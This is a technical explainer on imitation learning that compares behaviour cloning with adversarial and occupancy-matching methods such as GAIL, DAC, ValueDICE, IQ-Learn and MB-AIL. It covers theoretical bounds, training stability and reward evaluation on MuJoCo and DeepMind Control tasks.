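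In the two-action problem, with one feature per action, this difference is 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. Scaling the pair to length 1 gives weights of 0.71 and −0.71. The learner calculates these weights by subtraction, without training a classifier or a reward network, and then updates its policy to bring its totals closer to the expert's.

To find its own totals, the learner trains a network to predict the discounted sum of future features after each action. Researchers call these predictions successor features. Multiplying them by the weights gives a Q-function for the current reward, so the method needs no separate Q-network and works with standard actor-critic algorithms. If the features depend only on the state, it needs no expert actions either. (LS-IQ handles missing actions by training a network to infer them from consecutive states.)

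The method learns its features during training, and it worked best when the features were trained to predict the next state when combined with the action. Jain and colleagues tested the method with one demonstration on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, another set of MuJoCo-based simulations. Its mean normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors', and it outperformed IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning even though those methods received the expert's actions. When they replaced the policy optimiser with a weaker one, their method did almost as well, while the adversarial methods they tested got worse.

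All ten tasks run for a fixed 1,000 steps, so the comparison does not test how the method handles falls. Matching the feature totals guarantees the expert's return only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, which nobody can check without knowing that reward. The weights still change with the policy. In the two-action problem, a learner that fully maximised the first reward would pick A every time, and the difference would then favour B. Training therefore still needs gradual policy updates. When the learner matches the expert, the difference is zero, so there is no reward left to reuse.

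## The case for behaviour cloning, and how many demonstrations each approach needs

With GAIL, f-IRL and, on continuous tasks, IQ-Learn, a practitioner has to keep a policy up to date with a reward or Q-function that changes as the policy does. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it trains only a policy. It also needs no simulator, whereas GAIL takes about 3 million simulator steps on a MuJoCo locomotion task, according to *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

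Cloning also makes it easier to notice when training has gone wrong. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, followed a cloning run on Walker2d and found that the loss on held-out demonstrations, which can be computed without running the policy, was an excellent guide to the policy's return. GAIL has no equally clear signal, since its classifier could output 0.5 everywhere either because the learner matches the expert perfectly or because the classifier is poor.

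Joint training is therefore worthwhile only if its benefits justify the extra work. The main argument for it is that matching the expert's occupancy measure should work when there are too few demonstrations for copying actions to succeed.

### Why small errors might cost so much

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic form of this argument. Suppose an episode lasts H steps (H is not entropy here), the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The clone's return can then fall short of the expert's by an amount of order εH², up to a maximum of H.

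Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, informally derive how the clone's loss grows with the horizon H. The clone makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it gets no reward from then on, it loses the reward from the remaining H − t + 1 steps. When εH is small, the expected loss is about εH²/2. The loss is quadratic in H because a longer horizon gives the clone more chances to make a mistake and more reward to lose after one.

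MuJoCo episodes last up to 1,000 steps. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, εH² is 1,000, which is the largest return possible, so the bound is vacuous. The sum itself is about 368, so a clone that is right 99.9% of the time could still lose more than a third of the return.

If the learner's and expert's occupancy measures, averaged evenly over the H steps, differ by 0.001 in total variation, their average rewards differ by at most 0.001 per step. The learner therefore loses at most 1 point in 1,000.

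The two figures of 0.001 measure different things, so they don't show that joint training is hundreds of times better. The action error describes the clone's choices in the expert's states, before any drift, whereas the occupancy mismatch includes the drift and is 0.368 for the lost clone in the derivation. (The chain rule for KL divergence showed the same gap between action errors and state errors.) A learner also has to reach a mismatch of 0.001 from a finite number of demonstrations, and with only a handful, even the expert's recorded frequencies are likely to be further than that from its true occupancy measure.

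### What access to the environment can buy

It is fairer to compare how much return each kind of learner must lose, relative to the expert, when given the same number of demonstrations, N. Rajaraman and colleagues did this for problems with a finite number of states, |S|, and episodes of H steps, in which the expert may follow a different rule at each step. Cloning a deterministic expert loses at most about |S|H²/N. They proved that no other method using demonstrations alone can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

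More surprisingly, the same limit holds for a learner that practises for N episodes and can ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches. In a state it has never visited, the learner knows neither the right action nor where any action leads, and the proof constructs a problem in which reaching such states greatly reduces its reward. Ross and Bagnell's example of the H² penalty is weaker evidence against cloning. It shows that a policy with a given error rate can incur this penalty, but as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, cloning would reproduce the expert perfectly on that example after one demonstration.

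Knowing the environment's dynamics does help, and a simulator provides something close to that knowledge. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, Mimic-MD, copies the expert in every state that has a recorded action. In the remaining states, it chooses actions that bring its state distribution as close as possible to the expert's. Because it can calculate where each action leads, it can steer back from a state that no demonstration includes. Its loss is at most the smaller of H√(|S|/N) and |S|H^(3/2)/N.

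The table turns these bounds into numbers of demonstrations for H = 1,000, leaving out constants.

| Acceptable loss of return | Cloning | Mimic-MD, square-root bound | Mimic-MD, other bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points in 1,000 | 10,000 × \|S\| | 100 × \|S\| | 316 × \|S\| |
| 1 point in 1,000 | 1,000,000 × \|S\| | 1,000,000 × \|S\| | about 32,000 × \|S\| |

Knowing the dynamics reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 100 for a rough imitation and about 32 for a nearly perfect one. The square-root bound alone gives no advantage at the higher accuracy, because estimating a distribution precisely takes a lot of data.

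These results support the general case for practising in a simulator, but they don't directly cover GAIL on Hopper, because Hopper has infinitely many states and GAIL is a different algorithm from the one analysed. They also depend on the expert being deterministic. For a stochastic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues' upper bound was no better with known dynamics than without.

### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

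Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that cloning often doesn't pay the second factor of H. They consider the usual log loss, which maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over the demonstrations, and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes a deterministic expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's loss of return is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

where R is the largest possible return. With rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, R is at most H, so the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H². As a share of the maximum return, it doesn't depend on the length of the episode at all. For example, with a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of no more than 10%, whether the episodes last 50 steps or 5,000.

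The proof works with whole episodes. Given the same random outcomes in the dynamics, the clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The probability of a disagreement somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is acting. The clone loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement and at most R in an episode with one. Since this probability can be measured on the expert's episodes, where the training data come from, the proof needs no correction for covariate shift.

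This probability depends on how mistakes are spread across episodes, as well as on the average action error ε. Suppose ε is 0.001 and episodes last 1,000 steps. If mistakes occur independently at each step, about 63% of episodes contain at least one. If the clone instead gets every action wrong in only one episode out of 1,000, ε is the same, but the average loss is at most 1 point. The classic bound uses only ε, so it has to allow for widely scattered mistakes, while the new analysis limits the number of episodes that contain any.

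Rajaraman and colleagues' H² limit still holds because their policies can use a different rule at each step. With |S| states and |A| actions, the log of the number of candidate policies, log|Π|, is |S| log|A| for policies that use one rule throughout and H times as much for policies that can change it, which restores the missing factor of H. The usual MuJoCo policy is a single network applied at every step, so the milder bound is the relevant one.

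Foster and colleagues also prove that, in the milder case, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order H/N on every problem, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the expert. Joint training therefore has no general worst-case advantage over log-loss cloning there, though it may still do better on particular tasks.

The guarantee has conditions that matter in practice:

- The policy class must contain the expert, or come very close to it. If every candidate policy gets some of the expert's actions wrong, the loss can again grow with H², depending on how one measures the mismatch.
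- The expert must be deterministic. For a stochastic expert, the worst-case error shrinks only as 1/√N, and obtaining a useful policy may take on the order of H² demonstrations. Linear growth returns if no single action can change the expert's expected return by much.
- Longer episodes must not require a more complicated policy.

Foster and colleagues varied the episode length in Walker2d from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1. The clone's loss depended little on length. On the Atari game Beamrider, it fell as episodes grew longer, perhaps because each demonstration contained more data. But it rose with length in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex policy.

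The Walker2d test met the first two conditions by design. The clone had the same architecture as the expert, two layers of 64 units, and the researchers made the expert deterministic by always using its mean action. A human demonstrator would probably satisfy neither condition, so the experiment is good evidence that the theory applies to simulated experts but weaker evidence that it applies to people.

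### How subsampling handicaps cloning

Cloning did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers often thin the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's data contained about 50 state-action pairs per demonstration, whereas a complete episode has up to 1,000. Keeping only every twentieth pair leaves the clone without a recorded action for 19 of every 20 states on the expert's path.

Complete trajectories matter especially on MuJoCo because its dynamics are almost deterministic and its episodes start in nearly the same pose, so a clone that fits one complete trajectory well can retrace it. A clone that starts in a demonstrated state and makes no mistakes never reaches an unfamiliar state, so errors don't compound. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, for finite problems with deterministic dynamics and complete trajectories, cloning's performance loss grows with the episode length H instead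 of H². Thinning the trajectories removes this protection because the clone has no demonstrated actions for the steps left out.

Thinning the demonstrations removes most of the information behaviour cloning needs, but it harms occupancy-matching methods such as GAIL much less. Consecutive Hopper readings are only 0.008 seconds apart and nearly identical, so readings 0.16 seconds apart still give a fair estimate of how often the expert is in each posture.

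The practice is also hard to justify as a model of real use. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank thinned their own data, but they agreed with an earlier study by Hussenot and colleagues that there is little practical reason to do so. Someone who has recorded a complete robot trajectory would not normally discard 95% of it. Thinning does leave states that the demonstrations don't cover, as a more varied task would, but random dynamics and varied starting positions would do this more naturally. Li and colleagues recommend adding both to future benchmarks.

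### The ValueDICE re-examination

Using a single expert trajectory, Kostrikov and colleagues seemed to show that ValueDICE, the offline relative of IQ-Learn, could beat cloning by matching occupancies, even without interacting with the environment. This conflicted with the theory that no offline method can beat cloning in the worst case, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with one complete trajectory.

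The cloned policy did well early in training and then deteriorated, a typical sign of overfitting. Adding a small weight decay, which penalises the squared network weights, brought it level with ValueDICE and close to the expert. ValueDICE already included a different regulariser, so the original comparison was between a regularised method and an unregularised one. When Li and colleagues removed that regulariser, ValueDICE performed poorly.

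Two further results support this. Li and colleagues set ValueDICE's discount factor γ to 0, which removes the dynamics from its objective, and it could still outperform the unregularised clone. They also proved that with γ = 0 and finitely many states, the cloned policy is an optimal solution to ValueDICE's objective. For γ above 0, they analysed a related method that minimises the sum of absolute differences in occupancy. They proved that the cloned policy is this method's only optimal solution when the problem is finite, there is one demonstration, and training is restricted to the demonstrated states.

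Without practice in the environment or a model of its dynamics, neither action copying nor occupancy matching provides any information about what to do in states outside the data.

Letting ValueDICE practise made little difference when the trajectory was complete, which suggests that it succeeded for the same reason as the clone. With ten trajectories thinned to every twentieth pair, however, ValueDICE failed even with practice, while discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), a version of GAIL that reuses stored experience, still worked. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation, since DAC uses a target network (a slowly updated copy of the value network) and ValueDICE does not. But they did not test the target network's effect separately, and the two methods differ in other ways.

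After the re-examination, ValueDICE's offline scores no longer count as evidence against cloning, but DAC's success on thinned data still does. Joint training with practice in the environment can learn a good policy from data too sparse to clone. This ability matters only if data from the real task have such gaps.

### Which tasks can separate the methods

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods by what they match. GAIL matches reward moments, which are averages of candidate reward functions over the expert's and learner's behaviour. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE match action values in the expert's states. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) summarises the resulting theory as a game between a policy and a discriminator. An approximate solution to this game bounds the learner's loss if the discriminator can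 choose from a rich enough set of functions.

The distinction explains the extra factor of H. A reward is at most 1 per step, so if the learner and the expert differ by at most ε per step under every candidate reward, the learner loses at most εH in total. An action's value includes all the rewards that follow and can be as large as H, so a learner that picks the wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps can lose εH².

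Compounding errors greatly reduce return only when a single mistake is hard to recover from. Swamy and colleagues use a notion of recoverability to describe how well each family of methods can limit these errors. A simple version, which Foster and colleagues use, is the most return the expert would lose if it took one wrong action and then resumed its normal behaviour. On Hopper, the expert may lose almost no return after a small stumble, but a torque that makes a fall inevitable loses it the return from the rest of the episode.

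A cloned policy learns a correction only if a demonstration includes one, so it can fail even when recovery is possible. A learner can also acquire corrections by practising, or by having the expert label the states it reaches, as the DAgger algorithm of 2011 does. These methods therefore have an advantage in tasks where the learner drifts into states missing from the demonstrations and can recover from them. This drift is largely absent from MuJoCo tasks with complete trajectories, and thinning the trajectories introduces it artificially.

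Li and colleagues report a separate objection, raised by Spencer and colleagues in 2021, that these benchmarks leave out some of the harder cases in real imitation because the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly. For example, a driver may use a mirror that the robot's camera cannot see. More demonstrations would not remove the resulting error, and over a long drive it could compound as the classic bound allows. Swamy and colleagues' analysis and Spencer and colleagues' objection both suggest that a tie on standard MuJoCo tasks is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on such a drive.

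### Model-based bounds from 2025

By October 2025, theorists could compare how much data the approaches need for general classes of policies and rewards. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses MB-AIL, an algorithm that learns a reward from the demonstrations, learns a model of the dynamics from practice in the environment, and plans a policy using both. When several models fit the data, it plans with the one that predicts the highest return, which encourages exploration.

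Scale the rewards so that the largest return is 1, and suppose we want to come within x of the expert. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, MB-AIL needs

σ² log|R| / x² + log|R| / x

demonstrations. Here |R| is the number of candidate rewards (for infinite classes, a measure of their complexity), and σ² is the variance of the expert's return, taking the candidate reward for which it is largest. For a stochastic expert, the main term in the matching result for cloning is σ² log|Π| / x². Joint training therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the reward is simpler than the policy. At the extreme, someone who already knows the reward needs no demonstrations, because the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

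Cloning can need fewer demonstrations than occupancy matching when the expert is deterministic but the dynamics are random. It then needs about log|Π| / x demonstrations, because the expert's action in a state is the same however that state was reached. Occupancy matching has to estimate how often the expert visits each state, which varies between demonstrations because the dynamics are random. For example, with x = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, cloning needs about 100 log|Π| demonstrations and MB-AIL about 500 log|R|. By these bounds, MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations only if the reward class is less than a fifth as complex as the policy class.

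On MuJoCo, the dynamics and the usual expert are both nearly deterministic, so the variance term almost disappears and the comparison depends mainly on complexity. The true rewards are simple functions of speed and torque, which in principle favours joint training. But using a general neural network for the reward does not restrict it to such simple functions.

Li, Zhou and Zhang tested a practical version with 64 expert trajectories per task and three random seeds. They compared it with behaviour cloning, GAIL and OPT-AIL, a 2024 method that also explores optimistically but does not learn a dynamics model.

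| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

The difference was by far the largest on Humanoid, where MB-AIL reached 99% of the expert's return, compared with 34% for OPT-AIL and 6% for cloning. The model also reduced the practice needed to about 60,000 steps on Hopper and 120,000 on Walker2d, compared with 210,000 and 320,000 for OPT-AIL. On Hopper, 60,000 steps are eight minutes of simulated time, so the older objection that joint training takes millions of steps is now much weaker.

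The cloning scores are surprisingly low. In 2016, Ho and Ermon's clone reached 95% of the expert's return on Hopper from 25 thinned demonstrations, while the clone here reached 79% from 64. It also scored well below the regularised clones that Li, Xu and colleagues trained on one complete trajectory. Thinned data, a more variable expert or weak regularisation could each explain the low scores. The results therefore support the claim that a dynamics model improves joint training more strongly than the claim that cloning fails with 64 good demonstrations.

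Li, Zhou and Zhang tested whether rewards are simpler than policies by changing the size of each network on Walker2d. Halving the width of the reward network reduced the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 reduced it to 705. They take this to support the assumption behind their bound. However, Foster and colleagues' Walker2d expert had only 64 units per layer, so a policy that walks does not need 1,024. The drop may reflect how hard it is to train a smaller network with this algorithm rather than how complex a policy the task requires.

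### What the 2026 fast rate bounds

In MB-AIL's bound, halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations when the expert's return varies. Zhou and colleagues proved a faster rate in September 2026, of order 1/K + 1/N, which holds even for stochastic experts. N is the number of complete expert trajectories, which the algorithm reuses throughout training, and K is the number of practice episodes, each with one policy update and one reward update.

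The bound applies to the distance from the regularised game's saddle point. This distance is the objective's value under the best reward against the learned policy, minus its value under the policy that responds best to the learned reward. The learned policy is a mixture of the K training policies, with one picked at random at the start of each episode, and the learned reward is the average of the K training rewards.

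This differs from the loss of return that Foster and colleagues bound, so the fast rate does not contradict their proof that stochastic experts can require the slower rate. A rough calculation shows why the fast rate does not apply directly to the return. With rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty of strength α distorts the objective in proportion to α, but weakening the penalty makes the demonstration term in the bound grow like 1/(αN).

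Someone who cares about the expert's actual return has to keep both errors small. Ignoring constants, their sum α + 1/(αN) is smallest at α = 1/√N, where it equals 2/√N. With 100 demonstrations the sum is 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the 1/N term alone. Halving the sum takes four times as many demonstrations.

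## Is training reward and policy together stable?

The theoretical case for joint training assumes that the optimiser finds the saddle point of the max-min problem. That problem is convex-concave in the occupancy measure and reward, but not in the neural-network weights that GAIL and its relatives update with alternating gradient steps. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, call this alternation delicate because it combines unstable adversarial training with brittle reinforcement learning.

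### Gradient steps can circle the saddle point

Simple gradient steps can fail even on a convex-concave problem. In the two-action problem, let x be 0.9 minus the learner's probability of picking A, and let y be the reward for A minus the reward for B. Without entropy or a penalty, the difference between the expert's average reward and the learner's is xy. The policy update minimises xy over x, and the reward update maximises it over y. At the saddle point, x and y are both zero, so the learner matches the expert and the two actions earn the same reward.

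Suppose both updates take a step of size 0.1 at the same time. Then x becomes x − 0.1y, y becomes y + 0.1x, and x² + y² grows by 1% per step from any starting point. After 100 steps the pair is about 1.64 times as far from the saddle point as when it started. The learner picks A too rarely, so the reward for A rises. The learner then picks A more often, but when it reaches 90% the reward still favours A, so it overshoots. (The example ignores the limits on probabilities, which would eventually stop the spiral from growing.)

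GAIL updates the reward and policy in turn. If the second update uses the new value of x, the pair stays on a fixed ellipse around the saddle point and does not converge to it. The average of the points it visits does converge, which helps explain why some proofs concern an average of all the training policies.

A penalty on the reward can damp the motion. Subtracting y²/2 from the objective keeps the saddle point at zero, but 100 simultaneous steps of size 0.1 now reduce the distance to about 1% of its starting value. C-GAIL, a 2024 method, uses control theory to derive a damping term for GAIL that pulls the discriminator's output towards 0.5, its ideal value once the learner matches the expert.

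### What convergence results for GAIL prove

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that alternating gradient steps reach a stationary point, where both gradients are zero, though the policy there need not be good. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with a squared penalty on the weights, and that the policy's step size is small compared with the reward's. Maximum-likelihood IRL does the reverse, updating the reward slowly and the policy quickly. In both cases, whichever is updated faster can stay close to its best response to the other.

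Chen and colleagues also trained a neural-network reward, which their proof does not cover, on three tasks, including Hopper. It slightly outperformed the fixed-feature reward, but training tended to be unstable and took longer.

*When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) proves a stronger result, convergence to the global optimum, under stronger assumptions. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and an objective that is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, the same property that damped the spiral. Its algorithm also trains the reward almost to its optimum before every policy step, whereas GAIL takes one discriminator step. The penalty that makes the objective strongly concave also relaxes the requirement that the solution match the expert, so a designer has to balance stability against accuracy.

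Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, allow neural networks for both reward and policy. They define error as the most by which the expert can outperform the learner under any reward the network can represent. After T rounds, this error is proportional to 1/√T, apart from the bias that the penalty adds. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, a special type of linear dynamics, and training policies whose data cover the expert's states. It also requires two-layer networks whose width grows with the sixth power of T. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many rounds and, by this bound, 4,096 times as many units.

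The guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the T training policies at random at the start of each episode. People usually keep only the last policy, which has no such guarantee and, in the circling example, could be far from the expert's. Neither global result covers Hopper's continuous torques.

Convergence would not imply a recovered reward either, because GAIL's reward flattens as the learner comes to match the expert. Zhang and colleagues (a different group) raise this objection to the 2020 neural-network result in their 2025 work on maximum-likelihood IRL. The 2020 result shows that the learner's policy becomes indistinguishable from the expert's in expectation, but it does not cover the expert's reward. The 2025 guarantee concerns a reward that explains the demonstrations.

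### When the discriminator's task is too easy

Ho and Ermon's smallest Hopper data set has about 200 expert state-action pairs. A flexible discriminator can memorise them, giving outputs near 1 close to those pairs and near 0 everywhere else. GAIL's reward is then almost zero for everything the learner does, so it gives the policy no indication of which mistakes are smaller.

During training, the discriminator's accuracy stays near 100% while the learner's return stops improving. High accuracy is normal at the start, because an untrained learner's behaviour is easy to tell from the expert's. A more specific test is to run the discriminator on expert demonstrations kept out of training. If it classifies those as the learner's too, it has memorised its training examples instead of learning what expert behaviour looks like.

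Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, review ways to weaken the discriminator or make its task harder. These include using a smaller network, adding noise to the expert labels, and treating the learner's data as unlabelled instead of as known failures. They favour a gradient penalty, which adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

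λ · E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

The gradient is with respect to the state and action, k is a target slope, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A function whose slope never exceeds k is k-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most k times the distance between them. With k = 1, if D is 0.9 at an expert pair, it must be at least 0.8 at any pair 0.1 away. The learner's reward then rises as it approaches the demonstrations.

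The earlier table of distances gives another way to see this. If the learner and expert never visit the same state-action pairs, the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum however close their pairs are. Limiting the slope of the reward gives the Wasserstein distance instead, which falls as the pairs get closer. GAIL with a gradient penalty lies somewhere between the two. The penalty limits the slope only softly and only at sampled inputs, and its squared form also discourages slopes below k.

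A smooth reward also makes values easier to learn. Two nearly identical states can lead to slightly different rewards at every later step. Blondé and colleagues show that these differences can add up to a very large difference in value if nothing limits how sharply the reward varies. Their bounds also assume smooth dynamics and a smooth policy. This assumption may fail on Hopper when the foot hits the ground, because the impact changes the robot's motion abruptly.

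Blondé and colleagues conclude that their method needs a Lipschitz limit to learn anything on affordable hardware. In a much larger sweep, however, Orsini and colleagues found that ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay could often do as well. Blondé and colleagues reply that those regularisers also smooth the discriminator, but less directly.

### Old data in the replay buffer

GAIL discards its practice data after each round. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) introduced DAC, which keeps the data in a replay buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator on it. DAC also replaces TRPO with TD3, which learns a Q-function, or critic, from stored steps. DAC reduced the practice needed by a factor of about ten on average.

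The drawback is that the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. Suppose the learner in the two-action problem already picks A 90% of the time, as the expert does, but half of its stored data come from when it picked A only 50% of the time. A makes up 70% of the buffer, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5625 for A and 0.25 for B. GAIL's rewards are then 0.83 and 0.29, which push the learner to pick A even more often than the expert does. In training, the return could therefore reach the expert's level and then drift or oscillate.

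Importance weights would correct the mismatch by scaling each stored pair's contribution by how much more or less often the current policy visits it. In the example, the weights are 1.29 for A and 0.33 for B. On a robot, the learner would have to estimate these ratios in a high-dimensional space, and errors in them could make the discriminator's updates very noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without the weights. The mismatch shrinks without correction if the policy settles down and newer data replace the old.

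Stored rewards also go out of date, so DAC recalculates each step's reward with the latest discriminator whenever it draws that step from the buffer. The critic's estimates still reflect earlier rewards until further training updates them. To limit the resulting errors, TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also adds noise to the action when calculating a target value, so that similar actions get similar values.

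### Survival bias and absorbing states

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so a learner can increase its return by making the episode longer. Suppose the expert completes a task in 100 steps, which ends the episode. A learner that behaves like the expert earns 1.03 per step, as A did in the two-action problem, for a return of 103. A learner that idles for 1,000 steps earns only 0.18 per step, roughly what B earned, but its return is 180, so idling has the higher return even though the reward ranks the individual steps correctly.

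Discounting can hide this bias. At γ = 0.999, idling still earns a higher return than the expert-like run, 114 to 98, but at γ = 0.99 the expert-like run earns more, 65 to 18.

However, discounting does not always remove it. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. A learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The step back earns almost nothing but lets the learner repeat the rewarded step from state 1 to state 2. With an ideal discriminator and γ = 0.99, the route with the detour earns 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

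On Hopper the same bias helps, because the true reward also favours staying upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, which gave each step a reward of 0.69 regardless of the demonstrations. The learner still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed behaviour cloning. Some of GAIL's score on Hopper may therefore come from its reward being positive. A warning sign is that episodes reach the time limit while the learner's movement still looks nothing like the expert's.

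The log D reward has the opposite bias. It is always negative, so a learner can improve its return by falling over quickly. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner. Shorter episodes are the symptom in both cases. HalfCheetah has neither problem because its episodes never end early.

This happens because most implementations assign zero value to everything after an episode ends. A positive reward then encourages the learner to prolong the episode, and a negative one encourages it to end the episode early. DAC instead adds an absorbing state, which the learner enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it from the data. If that reward is r per step, entering the absorbing state is worth γr/(1 − γ), or 99r at γ = 0.99.

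In the 100-step task, the expert always reaches the absorbing state but an idling learner rarely does, so the discriminator gives that state a high reward, which encourages the learner to finish. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 both before and after the episode ends. Every step then earns a reward of 0.69, so the learner gains nothing by prolonging the episode. On Hopper, a good expert never falls, so only the learner's data contain the absorbing state, and the discriminator gives it a low reward.

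Only real endings, such as falls or completed tasks, should lead to the absorbing state. Stopping at Hopper's 1,000-step limit doesn't count, because the episode would otherwise have continued. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating the absorbing state's value with a formula, but this was much less stable than letting the critic learn it. On robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, GAIL's reward failed completely without absorbing states, while DAC learned quickly.

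### Removing the separate policy update

Barde and colleagues simplify the game by building a trainable policy into the discriminator. Their method, adversarial soft advantage fitting (ASAF), calculates the probability that a trajectory came from the expert as

D = q̃ / (q̃ + q)

Here q is the product of the previous policy's action probabilities along the trajectory, and q̃ is the same product for the trainable policy. The dynamics are the same for both policies, so they cancel. Training D to recognise the expert also trains the new policy, so the method needs no reinforcement learning step. The new policy then collects the next batch of data.

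In the two-action problem, the previous policy gives A a probability of 0.5. The best discriminator output for A is 0.643, as before, and ASAF can produce it only if the new policy gives A a probability of 0.9, so an ideal update reaches the expert's policy in one round.

Long trajectories make this harder. If one policy's action probabilities are 1% higher than the other's at each of 1,000 steps, the ratio of the two products of probabilities is about 21,000, and the discriminator's output is almost exactly 0 or 1. Barde and colleagues therefore also split trajectories into shorter windows. With windows of one step, the method assumes that learner and expert visit the same states equally often, which is true only once imitation has succeeded. ASAF was still competitive with standard methods on a variety of tasks.

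### Pretraining the reward as well as the policy

Starting GAIL from a cloned policy helps little while the reward still starts from random weights. Xu and colleagues, in their June 2026 paper, express the cost of a bad initial reward as one term in the bound on the learner's final loss:

(1/K) · [(expert's return − clone's return under the true reward) − (the same difference under the initial reward)]

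K is the number of training rounds. If the expert outperforms the clone by 100 points but both score the same under the initial reward, this term is 10 points after 10 rounds and 0.1 after 1,000. The term is larger if the clone scores higher than the expert under the initial reward. Pretraining the reward can therefore reduce the number of rounds needed, but it doesn't remove the error caused by having few demonstrations, which is a separate term in the bound.

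The term depends only on differences in return, which potential shaping does not change, so the log-probability of the cloned policy can serve as the initial reward. A cloned policy's errors compound when it acts, but the reward only has to score one state-action pair at a time. Xu and colleagues argue that these scores remain accurate near the expert's states.

The argument is weaker when the clone is further from the expert. With N demonstrations, co-pretraining reduces the reward term to order C|S||A|H²/(KN), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the episode length, and C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the clone's visit frequency to the expert's. If the clone visits a state the expert never reaches, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that states and actions are finite and that the algorithm finds the best reward exactly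 in every round.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight DeepMind Control tasks, using 10 or 20 expert trajectories and three random seeds. It learned at least as fast as the best existing adversarial methods on all eight tasks, and reached near-expert performance with much less practice on four. When only the policy was pretrained, the method learned about as fast as with no pretraining, and was unstable on two tasks.

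They also measured the reward error directly on six of the tasks, dividing it by the episode length. Pretraining reduced the error from 56.8 with a random initial reward to 1.5 on Walker Stand, and from 27.7 to 1.9 on Finger Spin. On Cartpole Swingup, its size rose from 2.7 to 10.8, with the opposite sign, even though this was one of the four tasks where the method saved the most practice. A negative error lowers the bound, so this result does not contradict the theorem, but it means a more accurate initial reward cannot explain all of the improvement.

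## Is the learned reward any good?

Stable training does not guarantee a useful reward. GAIL can imitate an expert almost perfectly and finish with a reward that is the same everywhere, whereas f-IRL, maximum-likelihood IRL and IQ-Learn should produce a reusable reward. Researchers test a learned reward in three ways, and it can pass one test but fail another. They compare its scores with those of the true reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, or train a new policy on it in an environment with different dynamics.

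### Correlation with the true reward

Garg and colleagues reported in 2021 that IQ-Learn's reward on Hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. They trained on ten demonstrations and compared the total learned reward in each episode with the true return. The correlations on other tasks were 0.99 on CartPole, 0.92 on the lunar-landing task, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong.

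Comparing whole episodes makes the test easy to pass on Hopper. If a hopper always moves at 2 metres per second but falls at different times, its true reward is about 3 per step, so its return is about three times the number of steps. The total from a constant reward of 1 per step, which doesn't depend on speed, would then correlate perfectly with the true return, but a policy trained on that reward would learn only to stay upright.

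GAIL's result suggests that this is a real problem. It scored 0.90 on the same comparison, even though its ideal final reward is a constant 0.69 per step. (SQIL scored 0.72.) IQ-Learn's 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that its reward captures more than survival. The 0.86 on HalfCheetah is more informative because every episode there lasts 1,000 steps.

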